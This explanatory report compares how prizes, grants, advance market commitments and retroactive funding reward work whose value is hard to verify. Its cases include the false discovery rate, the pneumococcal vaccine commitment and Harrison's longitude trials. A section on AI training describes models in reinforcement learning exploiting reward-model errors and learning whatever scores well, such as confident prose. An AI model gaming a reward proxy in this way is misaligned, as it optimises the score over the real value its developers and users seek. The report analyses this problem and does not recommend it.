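# What scientific prizes, contests and research funders show about rewarding hard-to-verify contributions

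## What makes a contribution hard to verify, and how can it be rewarded?

A hard-to-verify contribution is work whose value nobody can check easily and reliably when its reward is due. Much scientific research and many inventions fit this description. Governments have offered money for uncertain inventions for at least three centuries. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, dates a famous early case, the British government's prize for a method of measuring longitude, to 1714. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) to do research now have to judge the same kind of work much faster. In this report, an evaluator is any person, committee, fixed rule or AI model that assigns a score or a reward.

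A chess move is easy to reward, at least indirectly. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and received no reward for individual moves. Each game ended with a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and training then moved the program's estimate of each position in that game towards the final score. Such a score takes almost no effort to compute and can't be disputed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that four hours of this training were enough for AlphaZero to surpass Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

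In 1989, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg first submitted to a journal a statistical method for limiting the false discovery rate, the proportion of false claims among the discoveries. A scientist who tests twenty useless drugs, and accepts a 5 percent risk of error on each, will on average wrongly conclude that one of them works. The usual remedy guarded against even a single false discovery, which was so strict that it often ruled out real effects too. In *The False Discovery Rate*, an episode of the podcast Stats + Stories, Benjamini recalled that the paper needed three journals and came out only in 1995, and that one reviewer objected to a simulation with 64 tests because nobody did more than 20. The method found a large practical use around 2000, when biologists were comparing thousands of genes at a time. By 2019 it had more than 50,000 citations. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional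 biomedical data* calls it the most widely used way to control the false discovery rate.

A committee awarding money in 1995 could have confirmed that the mathematics was correct, but it had no way to look up the rest.

### Five difficulties

"Hard to verify" lumps together five difficulties, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes checking whether work is correct takes too much time or expertise. A car owner who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether the old gearbox was broken. Economists call such a repair a credence good. The seller knows more than the buyer beforehand, and often the buyer cannot verify the quality or type of service even afterwards (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Research has similar cases, such as a long proof that few people can read or an experiment that another laboratory would need a year to repeat. Benjamini and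 Hochberg's paper was unusually easy to check because its central result is a theorem.

Delay is a different problem, because everyone agrees on what would count as success but the evidence does not exist yet. A patient pays for a dental filling the same afternoon and learns in ten years whether it was a good one. In research the wait can be much longer. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) note in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that an innovation may emerge only after decades of work, under conditions that neither the funder nor the researcher could have described at the start. If funders postpone the reward until then, researchers need something else to live on, so only those with long-term financial support can afford to take part.

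Other contributions have real but diffuse benefits, spread so thinly over many people or later works that no one measurement captures them. A clearer road sign may save every driver two seconds. Over a year that could add up to a great deal, yet no driver would notice it or pay for it. The false discovery rate made many studies in genetics, brain research and other fields a little more trustworthy, but nobody tracks the total benefit. Diffuseness also explains why markets pay too little for research. One person's use of an idea does not stop another's, and imitators are hard to keep out. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) puts the innovator's share at a small fraction of the benefit to society, even after patents and public subsidies.

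The fourth difficulty is attribution, or deciding how much credit each contributor should get for a result. Suppose two movers earn $100 for carrying a piano downstairs, and neither can lift it alone. Removing either one loses the whole $100, so by that test each contributed $100, and their contributions add up to twice what there is to share. An equal split may be sensible, but it rests on convention rather than measurement. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described this kind of work in 1972. In a passage quoted in Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms*, they say that the members' inputs "do not yield identifiable, separate products". A later article, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes cases where measuring each person's contribution is possible but expensive from cases where it is impossible in principle, however much is spent on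 evaluation, because the team achieves something through its combination.

Last comes the comparison that nobody can observe. Someone takes a pill and the headache goes, but headaches also go by themselves. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution:

counterfactual impact = (value of the world with the work) − (value of the world without it)

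We can observe what happened after a contribution, but we can't observe what would have happened without it. When Benjamini sent the early result to the statistician John Tukey, he thought that somebody must already have done it, but nobody had. Still, if another group would have published the same idea in 1997, the 1995 paper's counterfactual impact was two years of earlier use, however many citations it received. Funders' own impact is uncertain for the same reason. Williams considers the fundamental problem in evaluating a prize to be estimating how innovation would have gone without it.

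Attribution and counterfactual impact can differ greatly. A sole author can deserve all the credit for a discovery but have made almost no difference to the world, because a rival was a month behind. A technician who kept an experiment running when it would otherwise have failed may have been essential to the result without being named on the paper. A prize committee has to decide whether to reward credit or impact, and the usual criterion, "the most important contribution", doesn't specify which.

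### When the money arrives, and who judges what

Clancy and colleagues describe a funding mechanism as specifying who gets paid, when, and on what condition. You can tell the main types apart by when the money arrives and who judges what.

| Reward | When the money arrives | Who judges what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | Reviewers judge a plan, a person's promise, or both | Howard Hughes Medical Institute: seven-year renewable awards for self-directed research |
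| Recognition prize | After the work, often long after | A committee compares finished work, with no target announced beforehand | Nobel Prizes; the Karl Pearson Prize, which Benjamini won in 2019 |
| Inducement prize | When a contestant reaches the target | Judges check the entry against a target they published in advance | Ansari XPRIZE: $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 km twice in two weeks |
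| Advance market commitment | As buyers take up the product | Experts check a specification, and users decide whether they want the product | $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of pneumococcal vaccine |
| Retroactive funding | After some of the benefits have appeared | Voters or experts judge how useful the work has been so far | Optimism's funding rounds for public software |

A grant funds an attempt regardless of the result, which economists call a push mechanism. The researcher does not have to wait for money, but the evaluator has to predict the result, and work is hardest to judge before it is done.

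An inducement prize, by contrast, is a pull mechanism: it pays for a result, and failed attempts get nothing. The sponsor need not know who is capable or which method is best, since contestants decide for themselves whether to enter. In return the sponsor has to say what success would look like before anyone has achieved it. The target can be a fixed line, as with the spacecraft, or a ranking. The US defence research agency DARPA paid $2 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest. Some goals will not go into such words at all. Clancy and colleagues offer AI safety as their example: a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks and still be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would be, or how to test for one. (Economists have built formal models of what a prize sponsor can do when it cannot measure value.)

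An advance market commitment lets users make part of the judgement. It is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a specification, provided that people want it. In Williams's example, a poor country pays $1 per vaccine treatment and the sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of treatments. If no country asks for the vaccine, the sponsors owe nothing, even if it passes its technical tests.

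Retroactive funding is the newest of the five under that name. Wang (2021), in *Retroactive public goods funding*, proposed that projects for the common good should have something like the "exit" at which start-up investors cash in, with the sum depending on how much public good the project had created. The proposal appeared on the blog of Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Optimism has since run several rounds of such payments. Its own account, *How Retro Funding Works*, bases the idea on the premise that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what might become useful. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* begins its review with the empirical question of whether they do agree.

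Retroactive funding looks much like a recognition prize, because both reward finished work without setting a target. But a recognition prize is mainly meant to honour a few people, usually with a sum that its founders fixed long before. Retroactive funding is meant to make payment proportional to benefit, and regular enough that people will start useful work in the hope of being paid.

Waiting to give a reward helps when a contribution's value takes time to show. It helps much less with working out who deserves credit or what would have happened without the contribution. It can make both harder, because by the time a method has proved itself, hundreds of people have improved and spread it. Benjamini credits visits, lectures and follow-up work by several other statisticians, including David Donoho and Bradley Efron, with getting his idea accepted. Their share of the result was probably easier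 to see in 1997 than it is now.

### Proxies and gaming

An evaluator that cannot measure value directly measures a proxy instead, which is a quantity that stands in for that value. Citations are a proxy for a paper's influence, and exam results are a proxy for what a pupil has learned. Every reward in the table relies on proxies somewhere. In 1992 a group of US electric utilities used two when it offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. The design had to meet a technical specification, and most of the money depended on the winner selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales are a better guide than a specification to whether people want a refrigerator, but they are still only a proxy for the electricity saved.

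Gaming means raising one's score on a proxy without raising the value it stands for. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, for example, some employees will hang up on customers. Gaming need not involve lying, and the person doing it may not even think of it as gaming. Ordinary errors in a proxy that nobody acts on are more or less random and may average out over many cases. But once money depends on the proxy, people look for places where it overstates value, so the errors are all in that direction.

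### Why AI developers have the same problem

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then changes the system to make high-reward behavior more likely. The system follows a policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training searches for the settings $\theta$ that maximize the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a whole sequence of actions, such as one game of chess or one attempt at writing a program.

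Nobody tells the system which of those actions was good. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes this as the classical credit-assignment problem. The outcome may depend on a long series of earlier choices, and the final score does not show which of them deserve the credit. This is again a problem of attribution, but among steps instead of people. DeepMind addressed it in AlphaZero by using 5,000 specialised chips to generate a very large number of games. Over enough games, a good move appears on the winning side more often than a bad one. This method works when each game takes few resources and its score is available immediately.

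The score itself can come from a program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists tasks where this is possible, including mathematics with checkable answers, formal proofs, games, and code that has to pass tests. Most other work has no such program, so developers often use a reward model, a second AI model that learns to score the first model's outputs, typically from human judgements of which answers are better. Developers then use these scores to train the first model or select among its outputs. A reward model approximates what people would say about the work, which in turn approximates what the work is worth.

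Both kinds of score can be gamed. A program that passes weak tests may still be wrong. A learned reward model is easier to game, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), because it is only an approximation, and a system in training can find and exploit its errors. Gaming also has worse consequences in training than in a human institution. A scientist who sees a weak paper win a medal can ignore it and continue doing better work, but a training procedure reinforces whatever scored well, regardless of why. If a reward model slightly prefers confident prose, the system learns to write confident prose.

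Rewards that come too rarely are also a problem. *T1* (2026) trained an AI system to carry out long tasks on a computer's command line, at first rewarding it only for solving the whole task. Many tasks were so hard that nearly every attempt scored zero, including attempts that met some of the requirements. *T1* then changed the reward to count how many separate checks an attempt passed, which let the system learn from partial progress. This method requires someone to write the checks in advance, much as an inducement prize requires a target.

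Long-horizon AI work, such as research, takes many steps, and its value may become clear only months or years later. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, define an autonomous research agent as a system, built on a language model, that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some of these agents write whole papers, which automated reviewers may then judge. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds greater independence for such agents more credible in fields where computers can verify results quickly, and less credible where claims must wait for validation or depend on physical experiments.

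A developer could wait ten years for the true score, but the model in training would be out of date by then, so the score has to come early, from a proxy. If someone had tried to train an agent to invent statistical methods in the early 1990s, a reward model that had learned from the referees of the time might well have given low scores to any method meant for more than twenty tests.

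## When can a prize work if the sponsor cannot measure value?

A sponsor who cannot judge an invention's value may still be able to pay for it sensibly if someone else can judge it and has a reason to be honest. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts as ways of paying for research. A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed period, while a contract pays a chosen researcher to do the work. The best choice depends on what the sponsor knows about value and cost compared with what the researcher knows.

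If the sponsor and the researchers both know an invention's value and cost, prizes and contracts do better than patents. Williams explains that a patent holder charges more than the product costs to make, so some people who would gladly pay its cost go without. Taxes to fund a prize also cause this kind of harm, which economists call deadweight loss, but a small tax on everybody causes less of it than a patent holder's markup, which acts like a large tax on the people who need a particular drug. Patents can do better when researchers know more than the sponsor and the sponsor has to set the terms in advance.

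In a simple example, a drug costs $40 million to develop and will be worth either $100 million or $10 million to society. The company knows which, but the government knows only that the two are equally likely. A prize below $40 million produces nothing. Any larger prize gets the drug developed even when it costs four times what it is worth, so society gains ½ × (100 − 40) + ½ × (10 − 40) = $15 million on average. With a patent that captures half the value, the company expects $50 million from the good drug and $5 million from the poor one, so it develops only the good one. Even if high prices destroy a quarter of that drug's value, society gains ½ × (75 − 40) = $17.5 million on average. If the government could tell the two cases apart, it would offer a prize only for the good drug, and society would gain $30 million on average.

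The patent's advantage in this example is small, and it disappears if high prices destroy more than $30 million of value. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, summarizes Wright's result as showing that patents tend to outperform prizes when sponsors cannot determine value and cost accurately. Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, add that value can change after the prize is paid. An AIDS vaccine may look promising for years and then fail against new variants. A patent holder's income would then fall, but a prize winner would already have the money.

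All this assumes that somebody pays for the invention. Nobody had to pay for Benjamini and Hochberg's method for limiting false discoveries, so a patent would not have indicated its value.

### Paying by sales

*Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) models an innovator who knows the demand for a product before doing the research, and a government that knows only how likely each level of demand is. In this model, neither a patent nor a fixed reward is better in general. A patent always gives the innovator too little incentive, but the incentive rises with the product's value. A fixed reward can be right on average, but it is the same however valuable the product is.

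In Shavell and van Ypersele's model, letting the innovator choose between a reward and a patent is always better than patents alone. If the government sets the reward slightly above the profit on the least profitable invention, only the innovators with the weakest products will take it. They would have earned about as much from a patent, so they do about as much research as before, but competitors can now sell the product at cost. Everyone else keeps the patent and is unaffected. Shavell and van Ypersele acknowledge that they leave out the economic damage from raising taxes to fund the rewards, which weakens the case.

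They think the most realistic reward is one tied to sales. The government waits to see the quantity sold, $q$, and then pays the average social value of all the products that might have sold that much:

$$r(q) = \mathbb{E}[s \mid q]$$

Here $s$ is the product's value to its users minus the cost of making it. The government can judge an invention after it has sold instead of when it is registered. It then only needs to know as much about $s$ as the innovator knew before the research, and innovators often guess badly.

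Sales are a proxy for value, though, and a company can inflate them. If the reward is $3 per pill and a pill costs ten cents to make, the company can profit by buying its own pills and throwing them away. Shavell and van Ypersele suggest in a footnote that the government police purchases. They also expect meaningless inventions to fail for lack of buyers. That seems too optimistic, because buyers rarely pay for one invention at a time. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, points out that General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claim a reward because the car sold.

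### Asking rivals to bid

Kremer's own proposal estimates a patent's value from bids by other companies in the same industry. Suppose an inventor offers the government the patent on a new drug. Rival companies submit sealed bids, and the top three are $100 million, $95 million and $90 million. The government doubles the third-highest bid and offers the inventor $180 million. (Kremer would also adjust for the usual gap between the highest and third-highest bids.) The inventor can refuse and keep the patent. If the inventor accepts, the government draws lots. Nine times in ten, say, it puts the patent in the public domain, and anyone may make the drug. Otherwise it sells the patent to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid, $95 million.

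The lottery gives companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. A company that bids above its own estimate may overpay, and one that bids below may miss a bargain. Without the lottery, companies could bid any amount at no cost.

Kremer doubles the payment because inventors capture only part of what their inventions are worth. He cites a study of seventeen innovations with an average return of 56 percent a year to society and 25 percent to the innovator, a ratio of a little over two. He multiplies two by 5/4 to account for the value that monopoly prices destroy, and by 4/3 because he guesses that a quarter of research money goes on duplicating existing products. That gives 3.33, but he uses two to be cautious. Because the same multiple applies to every patent, the buyout raises pay generally but does not single out the inventions whose benefits spread unusually far beyond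 the buyers.

The mark-up also protects bidders from overpaying on average when only the inventor knows what the patent is worth. Suppose that to everyone else, any value from zero to $100 million is equally likely. Without a mark-up, the inventor accepts a bid of $60 million only if the patent is worth less than that, so the bidder gets a patent worth $30 million on average. Any lower bid is too high for the same reason, so bids fall to zero. With a mark-up of two, a bid of $50 million becomes an offer of $100 million, which every inventor accepts. The average patent sold is then worth $50 million, the same as the bid.

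As with the two piano movers, it is hard to divide credit between patents that are worth more together. Suppose two patents are worth $10 million each on their own but $100 million together. Once one is free to use, the other is worth $90 million, so a government that buys them separately at twice the bids pays $360 million for a pair worth $200 million to society. Kremer proposes that the government buy such patents jointly or buy only one owner's. He also prefers to start with medicines, where a single patent often covers the whole product.

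He considers collusion perhaps the chief problem, and the example shows why. If the inventor bribes three companies to bid $150 million each, the government's offer rises from $180 million to $300 million. One time in ten, one of the bribed companies has to pay $150 million for a patent worth about $100 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. The inventor gains $120 million and can easily cover that loss.

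Kremer has several replies to the risk of collusion. Because the price depends on the third-highest bid, the inventor must bribe three companies instead of one, and any of them may reveal the scheme. The government can reward whistle-blowers and check whether frequent winners lose money on their purchases. If it suspects that a bid is inflated, it can also buy the patent at its own estimate and make the bidder pay the full bid. This measure looks the strongest, since bidders would no longer have a nine-in-ten chance of paying nothing for a false bid. A price ceiling based on later sales would help too, but officials might then have to estimate the drug's value per dose, which the auction was meant to avoid. Kremer also argues that peer review works fairly well even though it is open to collusion. That comparison is weak, because a reviewer rarely has a share of $120 million at stake.

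The scheme needs several companies able to use the patent. Kremer notes that fourteen firms made one common generic drug, oral albuterol sulfate. A new theorem or a method for checking other people's results might attract no bids.

Historical precedents are few. Kremer opens with the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photography patent in 1839, but Khan found that Daguerre never held a French patent and had lobbied for government money. Kremer's other case shows how a sponsor can back out after getting the invention if it hasn't yet paid in full. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the rights to the cotton gin. A year later the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid and had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed course in 1804.

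### When only part of the work is measured

Sales and bids do not measure what buyers do not notice. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what happens when an employer rewards the measurable part of a job but other parts also matter.

A worker divides effort between a measured task, $t_m$, and an unmeasured one, $t_u$. The employer sees an imperfect measure of the first, $x = \mu(t_m) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error. It pays a wage $w = \alpha x + \beta$, which is a fixed sum $\beta$ plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The worker then chooses $t_m$ and $t_u$ to make this as large as possible:

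$$\alpha\,\mu(t_m) + \beta - C(t_m + t_u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

$C$ is the personal burden of effort. The last term is the discomfort of uncertain pay, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, $r$, and the variance of the error, $\sigma^2$. The employer wants a benefit $B(t_m, t_u)$, but $B$ is not part of the worker's calculation, and $t_u$ enters it only as a burden. Any bonus therefore leads the worker to put all their effort into the measured task.

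Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work, so on a fixed wage they will do that much and divide it among tasks as the employer asks. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best bonus for the measured part is zero, even for a worker who does not mind risk. This may explain why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since the owner can measure lateness but not the contractor's care or the quality of their advice.

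Most people care how they spend their time, so the shift is usually more gradual. A scientist might split a 40-hour week between running experiments, which the employer can count, and checking them, which it can't. The value of the work is the hours spent running experiments multiplied by the hours spent checking them. The scientist prefers an even split. Moving one hour from checking to experiments is as unpleasant as losing $1, moving a second is as unpleasant as losing another $2, and so on. If the employer pays a bonus of $10 per hour of experiments, the scientist will move ten hours.

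| Bonus per hour of experiments | Hours on experiments | Hours on checking | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $10 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The measured output doubles while the value falls to zero, and an employer who looks only at the measure will think the bonus worked.

Besides paying a fixed wage, an employer can split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. Here, one scientist would earn a bonus for running experiments and another would earn a salary for checking them. They also cite research on electronics companies that fits the idea that measurement shapes contracts, though it shows only a correlation. The best predictor that a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents was difficulty in measuring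 each salesperson's sales.

The fixed wage works only if people already want to do the unmeasured work reasonably well. AI developers cannot simply copy it, because a model learns nothing from training that gives every output the same score.

### What waiting costs

If the value of work will show eventually, the sponsor can promise to pay then. But a promise of money later is worth less than money now. At an interest rate $i$, a payment $F$ due in $n$ years is worth $F/(1+i)^n$ today. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, use 5 percent in their model of a vaccine maker. At that rate, $1 million in 25 years is worth

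$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{1.05^{25}} \approx \$295{,}000$$

If only one project in ten will earn the money, each attempt is worth less than $30,000.

The sponsor could make up for the delay by promising $3.39 million instead, which need not cost it more, since $1 million invested at 5 percent a year grows to that amount in 25 years. But the prize is a weaker incentive for researchers who discount future money more heavily than the sponsor does. A start-up whose investors demand 10 percent a year would value the $3.39 million at about $313,000, less than a third of the original $1 million. The researchers must also believe that the sponsor will still exist in 25 years and will keep its promise more reliably than South Carolina did with Whitney.

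Even a shorter wait before rewarding work can improve which work people choose. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso modeled a worker who can either use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it reveals whether it is better. In the model, the pay scheme that best encourages workers to try the new method tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays for later success.

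In a hypothetical example, a familiar method succeeds half the time, while a new one has a 40 percent chance of always succeeding and a 60 percent chance of never succeeding. A bonus for success in the first year favours the familiar method, which has a 50 percent chance of earning it, against 40 percent for the new one. A bonus for success in the second year favours trying the new method first. If it works, the worker keeps using it and is certain to succeed. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method and still has an even chance. The overall chance of earning the bonus is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent, against 50 percent for someone who never experimented. This requires that the worker still have the job after a bad first year. Research funders that give scientists long awards hope for the same effect.

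### Letting countries judge a vaccine

Donors first tried an advance market commitment on a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. That year Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, supervised the programme.

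Companies signed ten-year contracts to supply vaccine for at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund added a subsidy on the first doses (Kremer, Levin and Snyder 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). According to Snyder and colleagues, the subsidy was another $3.50, so a company received $7 a dose at first. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. This was 15 percent of the 200 million that Gavi wanted, so each company could draw 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that covered about 64 million doses, a little over two years of each company's supply.

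Tying the money to promised capacity mattered a great deal. In the model by Snyder and colleagues, a single company with access to the whole fund would supply 55 million doses a year instead of 200 million. It would spend less on factories and still collect the entire $1.5 billion, though more slowly.

A binding promise also protects the supplier. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) describes the commitment as a solution to the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for its research and its factory, buyers can bargain the price down until it barely covers the cost of production. A company that expects this will build too little capacity or none.

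Kremer and colleagues regard the share of the price that countries pay as a market test. The sales target in the American utilities' refrigerator prize was also a market test. Whirlpool won on technical grounds in 1993, but its refrigerator sold poorly, and Williams reports that the company never received the prize.

The test was much weaker for the vaccine. The poorest countries paid 20 cents a dose for a $7 vaccine, so accepting it showed only that a government thought it was worth 20 cents and the trouble of delivering it. A refusal is hard to interpret too, because the health ministry may lack money or cold storage. India, by far the most populous eligible country, did not adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in part of the country.

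Leaving the decision to users also exposed companies to the risk of low demand. In a model by Snyder and colleagues, a company that faced equal chances of full demand and no demand would not promise any doses under the programme's rules. UNICEF, which bought the vaccines for Gavi, had guaranteed to buy 20, 15 and 10 percent of the promised supply in the first three years, however much countries requested. Adding this guarantee to the model restored the full supply.

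The vaccine immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to Kremer and colleagues. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using it and deliveries exceeded 160 million doses a year. The number of countries was still 60 in Gavi's final report on the programme, which covered 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021).

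It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine took nine years to get from rich countries to the first country eligible for Gavi's help, while the new ones arrived with almost no delay. But Snyder and colleagues warn that other programmes with the same aim began around the same time, and that the amount of money may have mattered more than the form of the promise.

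Kremer and colleagues later made a closer comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower pace, they calculate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcus. This evidence is useful, but it compares only two vaccines, and all three authors had helped to design the commitment. Snyder's earlier article also suggests that a change in funding priorities and early doubts about the rotavirus vaccine's safety in developing countries may have slowed its uptake, regardless of the commitment.

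Kremer and colleagues agree that they lack a valid counterfactual. They argue instead that vaccination cost only $83 for each year of healthy life saved, so even a small chance of speeding it up would justify the commitment. That is a good argument for spending money on the vaccine, but it doesn't show that a commitment was better than simply buying more doses.

Activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be judged against the lowest one at which companies would take part. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse $2. But they concede that both companies went on supplying at $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have accepted less from the start.

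The commitment probably sped up supply, though by an uncertain amount. There is much less reason to think it sped up invention. Both original vaccines were in late development before the donors pledged anything, and the planners had chosen them partly because late-stage vaccines could bring quick results. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. Money that Gavi had reserved for later suppliers may have encouraged it, but the project also received substantial direct funding.

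Economists first proposed these commitments for diseases such as malaria, where the research still had to be done. Kremer and colleagues think more distant targets might bring larger benefits, but they see why sponsors avoid them. Companies with a nearly finished product have the most reason to lobby, and a politician gains little from a vaccine that arrives after the next two elections.

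## Do contests with a fixed target get sponsors what they wanted?

The sponsor of an inducement prize usually wants something beyond the target itself. In 1714 the British Parliament wanted fewer shipwrecks. Four warships had struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly in 1707, and nearly 2,000 men had died. The disaster was widely blamed on the fleet not knowing its longitude, or how far east or west it was. Parliament couldn't pay for shipwrecks that did not happen, so it offered rewards for accuracy in finding longitude, in three tiers that Khan quotes.

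| Reward | Largest error allowed | At the equator | On a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree | 60 nautical miles | 4 minutes |
| £15,000 | 2/3 degree | 40 nautical miles | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| £20,000 | 1/2 degree | 30 nautical miles | 2 minutes |

The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025). To win it, a method had to determine a ship's longitude to within the permitted error on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. The Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", but did not specify whether one successful voyage would prove that.

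The last column of the table applies because the Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. If it is noon by the sun aboard ship when a clock set in Portsmouth shows four in the afternoon, the ship is 60 degrees west of Portsmouth. The clock may run fast or slow if its rate is steady and known, because the navigator can correct for that. The rival method used the moon as the clock. A navigator measured the angle between the moon and the sun or a star, then used printed tables to find the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur.

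The Act named more than twenty commissioners as judges, among them admirals, politicians, the Astronomer Royal and professors of mathematics and astronomy. The astronomers had the expertise to judge entries, but many of them also favoured a particular method. Isaac Newton, the most eminent of them, told the Admiralty in 1721 that the ablest astronomers, not watchmakers, would find the longitude. The commissioners' first recorded meeting was in 1737, to discuss a clock. In the 23 years before that, individual commissioners turned away more than a hundred proposals, according to *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022).

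### Harrison's clocks and their trials

John Harrison, a village carpenter who had taught himself to make clocks, took his drawings to London in 1730. The Astronomer Royal, Edmond Halley, sent him to the watchmaker George Graham, who lent him money. Harrison's first sea clock sailed to Lisbon and back in 1736. On the way home he correctly identified a headland that the ship's master, who was off by more than 60 miles, had mistaken for another. But History Today's *Longitude* reports documents suggesting that the clock had reached Lisbon with an error far too large to win the prize. That would explain why Harrison asked the commissioners for money to build a better clock rather than for a voyage to the West Indies. They granted him £500, half of it in advance.

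Harrison spent the next 22 years on three more timekeepers. The last, now called H4, was a watch about five inches across, and in November 1761 his son William took it to Jamaica. Over the 147 days of the voyage out and back, its total error was 1 minute 54.5 seconds, which was within the strictest limit. The commissioners nevertheless decided the trial was insufficient. They paid £1,500 and promised another £1,000 after a second voyage.

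In his 1767 *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, Harrison says that the commissioners would not let him name anyone to check the calculations, which he did not see for three years. He says that two of the three calculations proved nothing and the third was in his favour. Scoring a watch on arrival depended on astronomical observations, which the judges needed to establish the exact local time at both ports and the true longitude of the destination. Two commissioners doubted the observations made at Portsmouth.

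For the second trial, a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the commissioners sent an astronomer, Nevil Maskelyne, to make better observations. He was also testing the moon method, and had published a guide to it the year before. The watch's average error after 47 days was 39.2 seconds, about a third of what the top reward allowed.

On 9 February 1765 the commissioners agreed unanimously that the watch had determined the longitude within the required limit. They still withheld the reward because they did not know how the watch worked or whether anyone could make another. Maskelyne had become Astronomer Royal the day before, which made him a commissioner.

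Parliament then passed a new Act under which Harrison would get the first £10,000 for explaining the watch and handing over all four timekeepers, and the second when further watches had passed a trial. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* describes the Board's draft of these terms, which required the copies to meet the same half-degree limit. In August 1765 Harrison took H4 apart over six days in front of Maskelyne and six others, most of them watchmakers or scholars, and received his money in October.

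Harrison had trouble getting the second half of the reward. By his account, the Board took seven months to say how many watches it wanted and another eleven to propose a trial. The Board proposed that the new watches spend ten months at the Royal Observatory with Maskelyne and two months on a ship moored off the Kent coast. The original test had been a voyage of about six weeks, and the Board would not promise that passing the new one would be enough.

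Maskelyne meanwhile tested H4 itself at the observatory, and the result depended on how the test was scored. The watch was gaining nearly 20 seconds a day. Maskelyne compared its first six weeks with true time, without correcting for this gain, and concluded that nobody could rely on it to within a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Harrison used a later six weeks, in which the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, a steady 16.9 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that is an error of almost three degrees, six times the half-degree limit. Harrison argued that once a navigator allowed for this rate, the watch stayed within the limit over any other six weeks, apart from periods of frost and tests in positions that no ship would put it in.

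Harrison was right about the principle, since a known rate does no harm. He was less justified in choosing the rate, and which periods to exclude, after seeing the results. Neither the 1714 Act nor the instructions for this test had specified how to set the rate in advance, and that omission was enough to turn a pass into a failure.

In 1772 Harrison appealed to King George III, who had a new watch tested privately and was impressed. The Board refused to consider a trial that it had not ordered. Parliament ended the dispute in June 1773 by awarding £8,750 to Harrison, who was 80.

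### Who paid Harrison, and when?

Khan writes that 47 years passed before Harrison received any compensation, and that it then came from a source other than the Board. The payment records contradict this.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 to June 1762 | £4,000 | Building and improving the timekeepers; costs of the first trial |
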